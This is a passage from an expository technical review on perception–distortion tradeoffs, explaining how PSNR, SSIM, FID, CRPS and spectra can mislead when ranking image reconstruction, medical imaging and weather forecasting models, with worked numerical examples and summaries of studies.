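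Let $D^*$ be the minimum MSE and $P^*$ the Wasserstein-2 distance between the posterior means and the real images. The lowest MSE that a model can have while staying within a distance *P* of the real distribution is then:

$$D(P) = D^* + \left(\max(P^*-P,\,0)\right)^2$$

A perfect match has *P* = 0 and adds $(P^*)^2$ to the mean squared error. This extra error is the average squared distance under the best pairing of true images with posterior means, so it can't exceed $D^*$, the average when each true image is paired with its own posterior mean. The formula therefore agrees with Blau and Michaeli's bound, and it holds for any distribution of images. Freirich and colleagues also proved that blending the posterior mean with the best perfectly realistic output reaches every point on the curve between them, a result that *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) builds on.

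The simplest example is a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, measured with independent Gaussian noise that also has a variance of 1. The posterior mean is half the measurement, and its MSE is 0.5. The measurement has a variance of 2, so the posterior mean has a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.707, compared with 1 for the real signal. This reduced variation is the one-number equivalent of blur. The distance $P^*$ is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, and its square is 0.086. Matching the real distribution perfectly therefore raises the MSE to 0.5 + 0.086 = 0.586, which lowers PSNR by about 0.7 dB instead of 3 dB. The model only has to multiply the measurement by 0.707 instead of 0.5.

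The MSE rises with the square of the reduction in distance from the real distribution, so the first improvements in realism increase it the least. Halving that distance raises the MSE only from 0.5 to 0.521, which lowers PSNR by about 0.2 dB.

The rescaled measurement has a serious limitation, which becomes clear next to a posterior sample:

| Output | MSE | PSNR lost | Variance over all cases (truth: 1) | Variance for a given measurement (truth: 0.5) |
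|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the measurement (posterior mean) | 0.5 | 0 dB | 0.5 | 0 |
| Measurement × 0.707 | 0.586 | 0.7 dB | 1 | 0 |
| Posterior sample | 1.0 | 3.0 dB | 1 | 0.5 |

The rescaled measurement passes the loose test of distributional accuracy but fails the strict one, because it gives the same answer every time for the same measurement, with no indication that the truth might be different. A forecaster who needs correct probabilities for each case needs posterior samples, and a single posterior sample always has exactly twice the minimum MSE. Someone who needs only images with realistic statistics may be able to get them with a much smaller increase in MSE.

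A posterior sample has the lowest mean squared error of any realistic output only in special cases. According to Freirich and colleagues, this happens when the measurement determines some components of the image exactly and gives no information about the rest. The roof example with even odds is such a case, since the measurement fixes the average of the two pixels and gives no information about their difference. The researchers think most practical problems are not like this.

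### FID

The Fréchet inception distance applies the same idea to features instead of pixels. Researchers pass a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones through Inception, an image-recognition network that turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers. They calculate the mean *m* and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each set of lists, and then the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two bell curves with those means and covariances:

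$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal of the matrix, so the second part is a many-dimensional version of $(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$.

FID does not depend on which output belongs to which input. If a program shuffled reconstructed brain scans so that every patient received someone else's, the FID would stay the same. Blau and Michaeli similarly point out that a model could achieve perfect perceptual quality by ignoring the measurement and returning random real photographs. FID also relies on features that Inception learned from everyday photographs, which may not include the features that matter in a scan or a weather map. Because FID measures distances between features, it can't replace *P* in Freirich and colleagues' formula.

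### How close real models are to the limit

Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution methods that enlarge photographs four times in each direction. They measured realism with NIQE, which compares an image's statistics with those of natural photographs and needs no reference image. They measured distortion with six metrics, including RMSE and SSIM. On all six, no method combined very low distortion with very good realism. The RMSE of the most realistic methods was nearly $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the most accurate ones, a PSNR gap close to the theory's 3 dB.

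Low distortion and realism conflicted only among the methods nearest the limit. Further from it, a better method could improve both, and methods with lower distortion tended to be more realistic. PSNR should therefore rank weak models in roughly the right order of realism, but become misleading once the models are good.

A model can also score a lower PSNR for reasons unrelated to the tradeoff. In *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?*, Zuo, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave low-resolution photographs to Google's general-purpose image generator, with simple text prompts and no special training. The generator had the best NIQE on all three test sets, but its PSNR on the largest, DIV2K-Val, was 20.29 dB, compared with 24.58 dB for the best specialised model.

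That gap of 4.3 dB probably understates the distance from the minimum MSE, because the best specialised model was a GAN, not a regression model. Different averaging might explain part of the excess over 3 dB. Another likely cause is that the generator made errors that a realistic image doesn't require. Zuo and colleagues found that it sometimes added scenery beyond the edges of the original picture, which shifts everything inside it, and turned blurred text into sharp but wrong characters.

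### What people prefer

The best evidence on current super-resolution models comes from Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation*. They enlarged photographs by a factor of four with two GANs, three diffusion models and two transformer-based models. In a dark room with a calibrated screen, at least 15 people compared each pair of versions of the same picture side by side and chose the better-looking one. For each picture, the researchers then calculated how closely the PSNR and SSIM rankings of the models matched people's preferences. They did the same for three existing collections of human ratings.

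The table gives the average Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

| Test images | Models rated | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSD-SR | Early | 0.945 | 0.949 |
| QADS | Early | 0.727 | 0.927 |
| SRIQA-Bench | Recent | −0.346 | −0.282 |
| DIV2K | Recent, new study | −0.079 | −0.348 |
| RealSR | Recent, new study | −0.116 | −0.220 |
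| DRealSR | Recent, new study | −0.355 | −0.354 |
| Set5 and Set14 | Recent, new study | −0.204 | −0.321 |

PSNR and SSIM agreed well with people about early models but, on average, tended to rank recent ones in the opposite order, as Blau and Michaeli's analysis predicts. The correlations for recent models are mostly weak, so the rankings are not simply reversed. The scores are worse at identifying people's favourite. Random guessing among seven models would pick it about 14% of the time, but in the new study the model with the best SSIM was the favourite for only 2% to 6% of pictures, depending on the test set. The model with the best PSNR was the favourite for 19% of pictures on DIV2K and 1% to 6% on the other test sets.

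LPIPS did better on DIV2K, with a correlation of 0.415, but its correlation was close to zero on RealSR and negative on DRealSR. Su and colleagues suggest that poor reference images are partly to blame. People sometimes preferred a model's output to the real photograph, and did so for more than half of the pictures in Set5 and Set14. A metric that measures similarity to the reference can't give an image a higher score for looking better than the reference.

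The same finding limits what the study can establish, because people chose the image that looked best, which may not be the most accurate one. Diffusion models generally did well because they add attractive detail. Raters did notice some invented details. In one picture, the diffusion model SeeSR turned a white cloud into a seagull's wing, and this small error strongly affected their choices.

PSNR and SSIM did much better in a test of virtual try-on, in which a model generates a picture of a particular person wearing a particular garment. In *OpenVTON-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 76 raters scored images from nine models between 1 and 5 on the background, the person's identity, the garment's texture and shape, and overall realism. The Spearman correlation between these ratings and the models' scores on each metric was 0.767 for both PSNR and SSIM, and 0.867 for FID with its sign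 reversed.

The study's design favours pixel scores in two ways. The raters could see the real photograph, and most of the questions were about whether the model had preserved something, so the ratings test accuracy more than taste. The researchers say that the study does not measure unconstrained preference.

The models also differed far more in quality. Five had a PSNR between 22.6 and 26.3 dB and an average rating above 4.4, while the other four had a PSNR below 17 dB and an average rating below 3.8. Most of the correlation comes from the gap between these two groups. Within the top five, the Spearman correlation with the ratings, calculated from the published averages, is −0.1 for both PSNR and SSIM. YingHui, the highest-rated model, had the lowest PSNR of the five and the best FID. Five models with such similar ratings are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they provide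 no evidence that PSNR can distinguish between the leading models.

The type of image matters too. In the contest described in *ICME 2025 Grand Challenge on Video Super-Resolution for Video Conferencing* (2025), PSNR and SSIM correlated very weakly with viewers' ratings on two of the three tracks but strongly on the third, which consisted of screen content. Shared screens are often full of text, and viewers need the correct letters, so fewer reconstructions are equally good than for hair or leaves. An accurate reconstruction is therefore more likely to look good too.

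Showing people the reference does not always bring their judgments closer to the pixel scores. *VHA* (2026) had 200 people compare 540 super-resolution images with the originals and rate them specifically for hallucination. The images came from six methods, and each received about 20 ratings. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.162 for PSNR and 0.010 for SSIM. Unlike the virtual try-on figures, these correlations are for individual images, which are usually harder to rank than averages over whole models. Even so, SSIM gave almost no information about which images contained invented detail.

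## Why can a reconstruction with a better pixel score lead to worse decisions?

Many decisions depend on whether a quantity crosses a limit, such as whether enough rain will fall to flood a town. The posterior mean has the lowest expected MSE, but it can be far below the limit even when there is a serious chance that the true value will cross it. PSNR and SSIM also average over the whole image, so a model can erase a small lesion with almost no effect on its score.

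### A flood warning

Suppose a town has a 10% chance of 100 mm of rain and a 90% chance of none, given today's coarse weather data. More than 50 mm causes a flood. The town can put up barriers, which cost 1 and prevent all the damage. A flood without barriers costs 20.

The posterior mean is 10 mm. Its error is 90 mm one time in ten and 10 mm otherwise, so its MSE is 0.1 × 8,100 + 0.9 × 100 = 900. If the town puts up barriers only when the map shows more than 50 mm, it never puts them up, and its expected cost is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0.

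A posterior sample shows 100 mm one time in ten, whether or not the storm is coming. In 18% of cases it differs from the truth by 100 mm, so the MSE is 1,800. The barriers cost the town 0.1 on average. The storm arrives without barriers in place 9% of the time, which adds 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, for a total of 1.9.

The town could instead use the 10% probability directly. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 2 and the barriers cost 1, so the town puts them up.

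| What the town acts on | MSE of the map | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 900 | 2.0 |
| One posterior sample | 1,800 | 1.9 |
| 10% probability of a flood | no map needed | 1.0 |

The sample looks like real weather, but it is hardly more useful for this decision than the blurred map. When the storm comes, the sample fails to show it nine times in ten. Nearly all of the gain comes from knowing the probability, which neither map shows.

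The town could lower its alarm threshold from 50 mm to 5 mm so that the posterior mean triggers it. That works today, but a day when 10 mm of harmless drizzle is certain has the same posterior mean. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the average loss is 1.0 per day whether the town always puts up the barriers or never does. A town that knows the probabilities puts them up only on the risky days, which reduces the average loss to 0.5 per day.

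### Thresholds, maxima and totals

The posterior mean fails here because a threshold is a nonlinear function of the rainfall. Let *g*(*X*) be 1 if the rainfall *X* is above 50 mm and 0 otherwise. The town needs the probability of a flood, 0.1, which is the average of *g* over the possible outcomes. Applying the threshold to the average rainfall instead gives *g*(10) = 0. *Dual-space posterior sampling for Bayesian inference in constrained inverse problems* (2026) draws the same distinction for geophysical images, where averaging the possible images gives the posterior mean, but estimating a risk requires averaging a function like *g* over them.

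For a linear function, such as a total, the two calculations agree. Suppose that a storm will drop 100 mm on exactly one of 100 map cells, each equally likely, and leave the others dry:

| | True map | Posterior mean | Posterior sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over all cells | 100 mm | 100 mm | 100 mm |
| Highest value | 100 mm | 1 mm | 100 mm |
| Cells above 50 mm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected MSE | 0 | 99 | 198 |

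A reservoir manager who needs only the total rainfall can use the posterior mean. An engineer who wants to know how intense the worst rain will be, but not where it will fall, is much better off with the sample. Neither map is much use for choosing which street to protect, because the sample puts the storm in the right cell only one time in a hundred.

### Probabilities from many samples

The town can estimate the missing probability by drawing many samples from a generative model and calculating the fraction that show a flood. It then needs to know how high a probability justifies action. If a flood has probability *p*, and protection costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*, the expected loss without protection is *pL*, so protecting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. For the town, that threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

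Suppose the town puts up barriers whenever at least 5% of the samples show a flood, and that the samples come from the true posterior distribution:

| Number of samples | Chance that the town puts up barriers | Expected cost | MSE of the averaged samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.90 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.35 | 990 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.12 | 945 |
| 100 | 98% | 1.02 | 909 |

The average of 100 sampled maps has almost the lowest possible MSE, but the 50 mm alarm applied to it would still almost never trigger a warning. The useful information is how many samples exceed the threshold, which PSNR does not measure.

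People who would lose different amounts from a wrong decision also need different thresholds. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a farmer deciding whether to plant after the first rains. A 30% chance that the rains will stop again may be too much for someone who depends entirely on the crop, but acceptable to someone with another income. The researchers prove that calibrated probabilities, which match how often the event happens, serve each farmer at least as well as a yes-or-no message made from them. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers forecasts based on this work.

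The proof requires calibrated probabilities, which raw samples often don't give. Aitken and colleagues found that one of their AI weather models was overconfident, so they adjusted its probabilities and combined them with historical data on when the rains begin.

### Do probabilities help in practice?

Weather forecasters have tested this for decades. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) compared 14 coarse forecasts with one forecast at higher resolution. Each option needed roughly ten times as much computing as a single coarse forecast. The paper calculated how much users with different ratios of *C* to *L* would save by acting on each option. One day ahead, most users did better with the 14 forecasts; the exceptions were those whose ratio was between about 0.2 and 0.5. Five days ahead, virtually all users did better with the 14 forecasts.

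This is fairly strong evidence, because Zhu and colleagues gave the single forecast an advantage by calibrating it on the same three months they used for the test, while calibrating the 14 forecasts on an earlier month. However, the savings were hypothetical, and the forecasts predicted the height at which air pressure drops to about half its sea-level value, not damaging weather. An event meant that this height was in a particular tenth of its usual range.

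*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a newer test of AI forecasts, reports a similar result for unusually warm days. One day ahead, a single forecast was useful only to people with a ratio between 0.06 and 0.56, while an ensemble was useful from 0.01 to 0.71. A town with a ratio of 0.05, like the one above, would have gained nothing from the single forecast. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for extreme rain. It treats a single forecast as an ensemble of one, so the forecast probability of extreme rain can only be 0 or 1.

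Which of two good ensembles is better can depend on the decision. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) compared a diffusion model, ArchesWeatherGen, with the conventional ensemble run by Europe's main forecasting centre. The two scored similarly on the overall accuracy of their temperature probabilities. But in simulations of growers deciding whether to protect crops from frost 15 days ahead, the diffusion model led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops and up to 11% higher for frost-sensitive ones. The costs were invented, and each model had its own reference data, so the percentages are less reliable than the finding that the ranking depends on the threshold.

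The same approach can be used on medical images. Adler and Öktem (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Inversion*, simulated a CT scan at 2% of the normal X-ray dose, in which the liver seemed to contain a dark spot that might be a tumour. They trained a GAN and used it to generate 1,000 posterior samples. In more than 95% of them, the spot differed from the surrounding liver by more than a set amount, and the normal-dose scan confirmed that it was there. The posterior mean, computed from the same samples, was heavily smoothed. A correct answer on one patient can't show whether the probabilities are calibrated, and the GAN was trained on only nine other scans.

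### Erasing a lesion

If, given the measurement, there is a 10% chance that a lesion is present, the posterior mean shows it at a tenth of its true contrast. A reader could easily miss the lesion, but the lost contrast would hardly lower the pixel scores.

Suppose that a lesion fills a fraction *f* of the voxels, the three-dimensional pixels of a scan. A faithful model has the same MSE, *e*, inside the lesion as everywhere else. A second model is identical except that it erases the lesion, which makes the MSE there *r* times larger. Its MSE over the whole scan is:

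$$f \times re + (1-f)\times e = e\,\left(1+f(r-1)\right)$$

PSNR depends on the logarithm of the MSE, so erasing the lesion lowers it by:

$$10\log_{10}\left(1+f(r-1)\right)\ \text{dB}$$

The review *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to brain infarcts, areas of tissue that have died for lack of blood. An infarct of 100 mm³ is about 6 mm across, large enough to see on a clinical scan. In a brain of 1.2 to 1.6 litres, *f* is between 0.00006 and 0.00008. With *r* = 100, erasing the infarct lowers PSNR by only 0.027 to 0.036 dB. Erasing a 500 mm³ infarct lowers PSNR by about 0.15 dB, and erasing a 5 mm³ bleed lowers it by less than 0.002 dB, which would disappear when the score is rounded to two decimal places.

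These numbers come from the formula, not from real reconstructions, and they depend on *r*. An *r* of 100 means the typical error inside the lesion is ten times the typical error elsewhere. At a PSNR of 35 dB, erasing a lesion that differs from its surroundings by about 18% of the data range would give this value. At 45 dB, erasing the same lesion would make *r* about 1,000 and lower the PSNR by about 0.3 dB. PSNR is therefore more sensitive to erased lesions when the rest of the image is very accurate.

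Even so, a small improvement elsewhere can outweigh the loss. With *r* = 100, a model that erases the 100 mm³ infarct but has 1% less squared error in the rest of the brain gets a slightly higher PSNR than the model that keeps the infarct.

PSNR also ignores the direction of an error. Adding a false lesion to healthy tissue lowers PSNR as much as erasing a real one of the same size and contrast, although the consequences for the patient are different.

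Computing PSNR only within a 20 mm cube around the infarct would make its loss obvious, because erasing the infarct lowers PSNR there by about 3.5 dB. But the researcher has to know where the lesion is, and false lesions outside the cube wouldn't affect the score.

Checking the reconstruction against the recorded k-space data doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Mai and colleagues point out, this check can't detect changes that affect only the skipped data. A small lesion contributes to both the recorded and the skipped frequencies, so a model can weaken or distort it while matching every recorded value.

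### The classification-distortion-perception tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli proved their result for distortion and realism. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, added a simple decision, sorting each image into one of two classes, such as "lesion" and "no lesion". They used a fixed classifier $c_0$ and asked how low its error rate $\varepsilon$ could be if the distortion must not exceed *D* and the distance from the distribution of real images must not exceed *P*:

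$$C(D,P) = \min\ \varepsilon(\hat{X}\,|\,c_0)\quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat{X})]\le D,\quad d(p_X,p_{\hat{X}})\le P$$

They proved that *C* never rises when *D* or *P* increases and that it is convex for most common choices of *d*. The proof follows Blau and Michaeli's, since choosing between two models at random averages their error rates as well as their distortion. A model with nearly the lowest possible distortion may therefore have to make many more classification errors to gain a little more PSNR.

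Their example uses single numbers instead of images. 70% of the true values come from a bell curve centred on −1 and the other 30% from one centred on 1, both with variance 1. The measurement adds noise with variance 1, and the restoration model can only multiply the measurement by a constant *a*. The classifier is the best one for the original, noise-free values. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints*, worked out which *a* is best for each criterion, and the other figures follow from the setup:

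| Multiplier *a* | Best for | MSE | Classification errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Classification | 0.750 | 20.4% |
| 0.67 | MSE | 0.667 | 20.6% |
| 0.81 | Realism | 0.728 | 20.9% |

The classifier assigns values above 0.42 to the second class. The best threshold for the noisy measurements is 0.85, and halving the measurements moves it to 0.42. Halving therefore matches the classifier's threshold, but it shrinks the values more than is best for the MSE. The three criteria conflict only slightly. Choosing the best *a* for classification lowers PSNR by 0.5 dB and avoids only 0.2 errors per 100 cases.

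Liu and colleagues also trained small networks to restore noisy or shrunken images, mostly of handwritten digits. They varied how much the training rewarded low MSE, realism and correct classification. Better classification came with higher MSE, less realism or both. However, they used the same classifier for the training reward and the test, so a network could have learned to suit that classifier in particular. The researchers thought the digits also became easier for people to recognise, but they judged this by looking at the images themselves.

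### Adapting the classifier

The second version of the theorem allows the best possible classifier for each model's output. Liu and colleagues proved that the lowest error rate still never rises as the limits on distortion and realism loosen. They did not prove that the error rate is a convex function of those limits, and suspect that it may not be.

Adapting the decision rule to the reconstruction removes the conflict in the single-number example. Multiplying by *a* loses no information, so a classifier that adjusts its threshold to match has a 20.4% error rate whatever *a* is. Adapting the rule does not help in the flood example, because the posterior mean is 10 mm for both the risky day and the drizzly day.

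Liu and colleagues also proved that the best classifier for restored images can't beat the best classifier for the raw measurements, because processing a measurement can't add information about which class it belongs to. They therefore recommend training a classifier directly on degraded images if the cause of the degradation is known. In practice, many programs were trained on clear images and doctors on ordinary scans, so a reconstruction can still help them. GeoSR-Bench falls between these two cases, because Li and colleagues adapted the mapping networks to each model's output, but with limited training data.

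### What the theorem does not show

Liu and colleagues conclude that distortion, realism and classification error can't all be at their best at once. Their theorem alone doesn't establish this for every problem, because it shows only that a curve never rises. The curve can still be flat, as it is when the classifier adapts to the single numbers. The conflict also disappears when the measurement determines the true image, because returning that image is best on all three criteria.

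The theorem also does not imply that any particular pair of real models must rank in one order by pixel score and the opposite order by task performance. It gives the lowest error rate any model could reach within the limits, and real models may be far from it. A better-designed model can therefore have both a higher PSNR and fewer classification errors than a weaker one. In GeoSR-Bench, the order of ATD and UPSR reversed on the Texas roads but not on the Wisconsin buildings. The theorem is compatible with both results and could not have predicted either.

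## What do spectra and probability scores show about weather and climate models?

Generative weather models usually reproduce fine-scale variation and estimate probabilities better than regression models. Their RMSE can be lower or higher, depending largely on whether researchers scored a single generated map or the average of many. However, a model can do well on all these measures and still fail to produce the heaviest rain.

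### The double penalty

Suppose a storm drops 20 mm of rain on the fifth cell in a row of ten grid cells and leaves the others dry. A model forecasts the same storm in the sixth cell. The forecast is wrong by 20 mm in both cells, because it missed the rain in the fifth and predicted rain in the sixth that never fell. Meteorologists call this the double penalty.

This sharp forecast puts the 20 mm storm in the wrong cell, so it is wrong in two of the ten cells and its MSE is (400 + 400)/10 = 80. A forecast of no rain is wrong in only one cell, so its MSE is 40. A smeared forecast, with 10 mm in each of the two cells, has an MSE of (100 + 100)/10 = 20. Its PSNR is 6 dB higher than the sharp forecast's, although its peak rainfall is only half the true peak.

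The fraction skill score allows for small displacements. The researcher picks a rainfall threshold and moves a window across the map, recording what fraction of the cells in each window exceeds the threshold. If the fractions are $P_f$ in the forecast and $P_o$ in the reference, the score is:

$$\text{FSS} = 1-\frac{\sum (P_f-P_o)^2}{\sum P_f^2+\sum P_o^2}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast with no skill scores 0. With a threshold of 15 mm and windows three cells wide, the forecast with the displaced storm scores 0.67. The other two forecasts score 0 because neither has a cell above 15 mm.

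### Power spectra and extreme quantiles

A power spectrum measures how much a map varies at each spatial scale. The Fourier transform splits the map into waves of different lengths, and the power at each wavelength is the squared strength of that wave. For a row of *N* cells with values $x_n$, the power of the wave that repeats *k* times along the row is:

$$P(k) = \left|\sum_{n} x_n\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}\right|^2$$

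For a two-dimensional map, researchers average the power over all directions, which gives one curve from long wavelengths to short ones.

In the ten-cell example, the true storm has a power of 400 at every wavelength. The displaced storm has the same spectrum, because moving a pattern along the row changes where the waves peak but not their strength. The smeared storm has a power of 362 at a wavelength of ten cells, which is 90% of the true value, but none at a wavelength of two cells. A blurred map's spectrum is typically close to the truth at long wavelengths and too low at short ones.

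Quantile errors show whether a model produces enough extreme values. The 99th percentile of daily rainfall, for example, is the amount that only 1% of days exceed. Researchers calculate it separately for the model's output and the reference, then compare the two. Like a spectrum, this comparison does not account for when or where the rain fell.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, tests the probabilities for each case. For an ensemble of *n* values $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and an actual outcome *y*, it is:

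$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}|x_k-y| - \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}|x_k-x_l|$$

A lower CRPS is better. The first term is the average error of the ensemble members. The second term measures how much the members differ from each other, and is subtracted so that an ensemble isn't penalized for spread that reflects real uncertainty. If the ensemble is {0, 20} and the outcome is 20, the first term is (20 + 0)/2 = 10 and the second is (20 + 20)/8 = 5, so the CRPS is 10 − 5 = 5. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

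Here are the scores for the storm, including an ensemble of two maps, one with the storm in the right cell and one with it a cell away:

| Forecast | MSE | Power at the shortest wavelength (truth: 400) | Fraction skill score | CRPS in mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm one cell off | 80 | 400 | 0.67 | 4 |
| No storm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Storm smeared over both cells | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ensemble of two maps | 20 (average map) | 400 (each map) | 0.83 (average of the maps) | 1 |

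The average of the two maps is the smeared storm, so the ensemble and the blurred forecast get the same MSE. Their CRPS scores differ, but the forecast of no storm gets a better CRPS than the forecast of a displaced storm. A single sharp map therefore still incurs the double penalty under CRPS.

### Why CRPS favours ensembles over single forecasts

If 0 mm and 20 mm are equally likely in one cell, any single forecast between them has an average absolute error of 10 mm, while the ensemble {0, 20} has a CRPS of 5 mm whichever happens. For a bell-shaped distribution, a large and perfectly calibrated ensemble has an average CRPS about 29% lower than the best possible single forecast.

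An ensemble can therefore beat a regression model on CRPS without any new information about the weather on a given day. If the uncertainty is bell-shaped and equally wide every day, adding a fixed error margin to the regression map lowers its CRPS by the full 29%. To show that a generative model's uncertainty is more informative than that, researchers need to compare it with a regression model that also has an error margin, which few of them do.

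Small ensembles also score worse on average. If a model draws two members at random from the two equally likely outcomes, the two match half the time, and the average CRPS is 7.5 instead of 5. A "fair" version of the score corrects this by replacing $n^2$ with $n(n-1)$ in the second term, assuming that the members are random draws.

### What forecasters chose in 2021

In an early study of rain radar, *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021) showed how far these scores can be from expert judgment. They trained a generative model much like a GAN to forecast British rainfall up to 90 minutes ahead on a grid of 1-kilometre cells. One discriminator judged single radar maps and another judged sequences. The researchers also penalised differences between the average of several generated forecasts and the real radar. Without that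 penalty, the forecasts were only about as accurate as assuming that the current rain would stay where it was.

They compared it with PySTEPS, a standard system that moves the observed rain along and adds random variation, and with two other neural networks, a UNet and an Axial Attention model. One of their measures was the critical success index, which is the number of cells where both the forecast and the radar exceeded a threshold, divided by the number where at least one did. Like the MSE, it penalises a displaced storm twice, and it can favour blurred forecasts when the threshold is low. In the ten-cell example with a threshold of 5 mm, the smeared storm scores 0.5 and the displaced one 0.

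All three neural networks beat PySTEPS on this index and scored similarly to each other. But the power spectra showed that the UNet's 90-minute forecasts had no more fine-scale variation than radar images averaged to 32-kilometre cells, and Axial Attention's had no more than radar images averaged to 16-kilometre cells. The generative model's spectrum matched the radar's.

CRPS also did not reveal the problem when Ravuri and colleagues calculated it for individual cells, because Axial Attention did about as well as the generative model. When they calculated it for the average or maximum rainfall over larger areas, Axial Attention did much worse. It produced probabilities for each location separately, so its maps did not contain realistic areas of rain.

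Fifty-six Met Office forecasters ranked forecasts from PySTEPS, Axial Attention and the generative model by accuracy and value. The comparison did not include the UNet. The forecasts were anonymous and in random order, and the forecasters could see what had actually happened. They ranked the generative model first in 88% of medium-rain cases and 89% of heavy-rain cases. These rankings reflect expert opinion of the maps and do not test the warnings that forecasters would have issued from them.

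### One map or the average of many

CorrDiff, the downscaling model for Taiwan, is a good example of how the choice of output affects the ranking. Mardani and colleagues compared its regression step alone with the full model on 205 randomly chosen times. These are the errors, with CorrDiff's mean absolute error (MAE) calculated from the average of 32 maps:

| | Radar reflectivity (dBZ) | Temperature (°C) | East–west wind (m/s) | North–south wind (m/s) |
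|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, MAE and CRPS | 2.51 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| CorrDiff, MAE | 2.54 | 0.65 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| CorrDiff, CRPS | 1.90 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

CorrDiff and its regression step have nearly the same MAE, but CorrDiff's CRPS is 14% to 24% lower overall and was lower at all 205 times. If the uncertainty were bell-shaped, an ensemble with the right spread could lower CRPS by 29%, so the smaller improvement fits the finding that CorrDiff's ensembles were too narrow.

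*China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* (2025) applied the same design to China, and the regression model had a clearly lower MAE than CorrDiff. For east–west wind, the MAE was 0.70 m/s for regression, 0.98 m/s for CorrDiff and 1.10 m/s for the coarse input. CorrDiff's error was 1.4 times that of regression, which is the ratio theory predicts for a single posterior sample when the uncertainty is Gaussian. The researchers probably scored one generated map at a time. If so, the gap is weak evidence about the quality of the diffusion model.

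Spectra from Taiwan show that the diffusion step restored missing variation in radar reflectivity at every scale, in wind at scales of 10 to 200 kilometres, and to a lesser extent in temperature. The step did not always improve the extremes. The overall distribution of wind speeds was virtually the same with and without it, although the wind's spectrum improved.

The benefit also depends on location. Dumont Le Brazidec, Lang and colleagues (2025) sharpened global forecasts from 100-kilometre to 30-kilometre cells in *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models*. Over the Himalayas, the terrain and the coarse forecast largely determine the detail, and a regression model's output differed little from a diffusion model's. Over the Amazon, the coarse forecast determines much less of the detail, and regression tends to produce overly smooth maps. The ranking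 of two models can therefore depend on how much of the test region is mountainous.

### Four emulators of French rainfall

The most thorough of these comparisons is the French study by Legasa and colleagues. They trained four emulators, neural networks that imitate a computationally demanding regional climate simulation, to turn weather on a grid of roughly 150-kilometre cells into daily rainfall on 12.5-kilometre cells. The rainfall map has 64 by 64 cells and covers most of mainland France and part of Spain. The training data came from a simulation of 1951 to 2100 with high greenhouse gas emissions, and the test data covered 2005 to 2100 in a simulation with lower emissions.

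Asym is a regression model with a training penalty designed to capture heavy rain. B-Gamma predicts the chance of rain and a distribution of amounts for each cell. ParamDiffusion is a diffusion model that turns B-Gamma's distributions into complete maps, and CPMGEM is a larger diffusion model that works directly from the large-scale weather.

| Emulator | RMSE in mm | Fine-scale variation | Time to simulate 2005–2100 once |
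|---|---|---|---|
| Asym | 3.50 | Too little | Under 10 seconds |
| B-Gamma | 3.48 | Inconsistent, with speckled maps | Under a minute |
| ParamDiffusion | 3.29 | Realistic | 16 hours |
| CPMGEM | 3.18 | Realistic | 48 hours |

The diffusion models have both the best RMSE and the most realistic spectra, so there is no rank reversal here. However, the RMSE for every emulator except Asym is calculated from the average of 50 simulations, which nobody would use as a realistic map. If CPMGEM's simulations are close to true posterior samples, a single simulation would have an RMSE of about 4.5 mm, much worse than Asym's, and the RMSE ranking would reverse.

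A regression model could also reach a lower RMSE than Asym, whose training penalty accepts some extra squared error to predict heavy rain better. Legasa and colleagues suggest another reason for the gap: the diffusion models have much larger and more complex networks. ParamDiffusion has about 16 million parameters and CPMGEM 63 million, while Asym has 0.39 million.

### Tails and a stronger baseline

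Asym reproduced extremes better than its smooth maps might suggest. At 95% of grid cells, it either overestimated the 99th percentile of wet-day rainfall or underestimated it by no more than 13%. The diffusion models did better still, underestimating the average rainfall over the whole map by at most about 1 mm on the wettest 3% of days.

A diffusion model's advantage depends on the model it is compared with. The study that introduced CPMGEM compared it only with a regression model trained on MSE, a penalty that earlier work had shown to be poor for rainfall. Legasa and colleagues argue that such comparisons may overstate the gain from diffusion models. Training a regression model with a penalty suited to rainfall closes part of the gap with almost no extra computation, although Asym's maps still lack fine detail.

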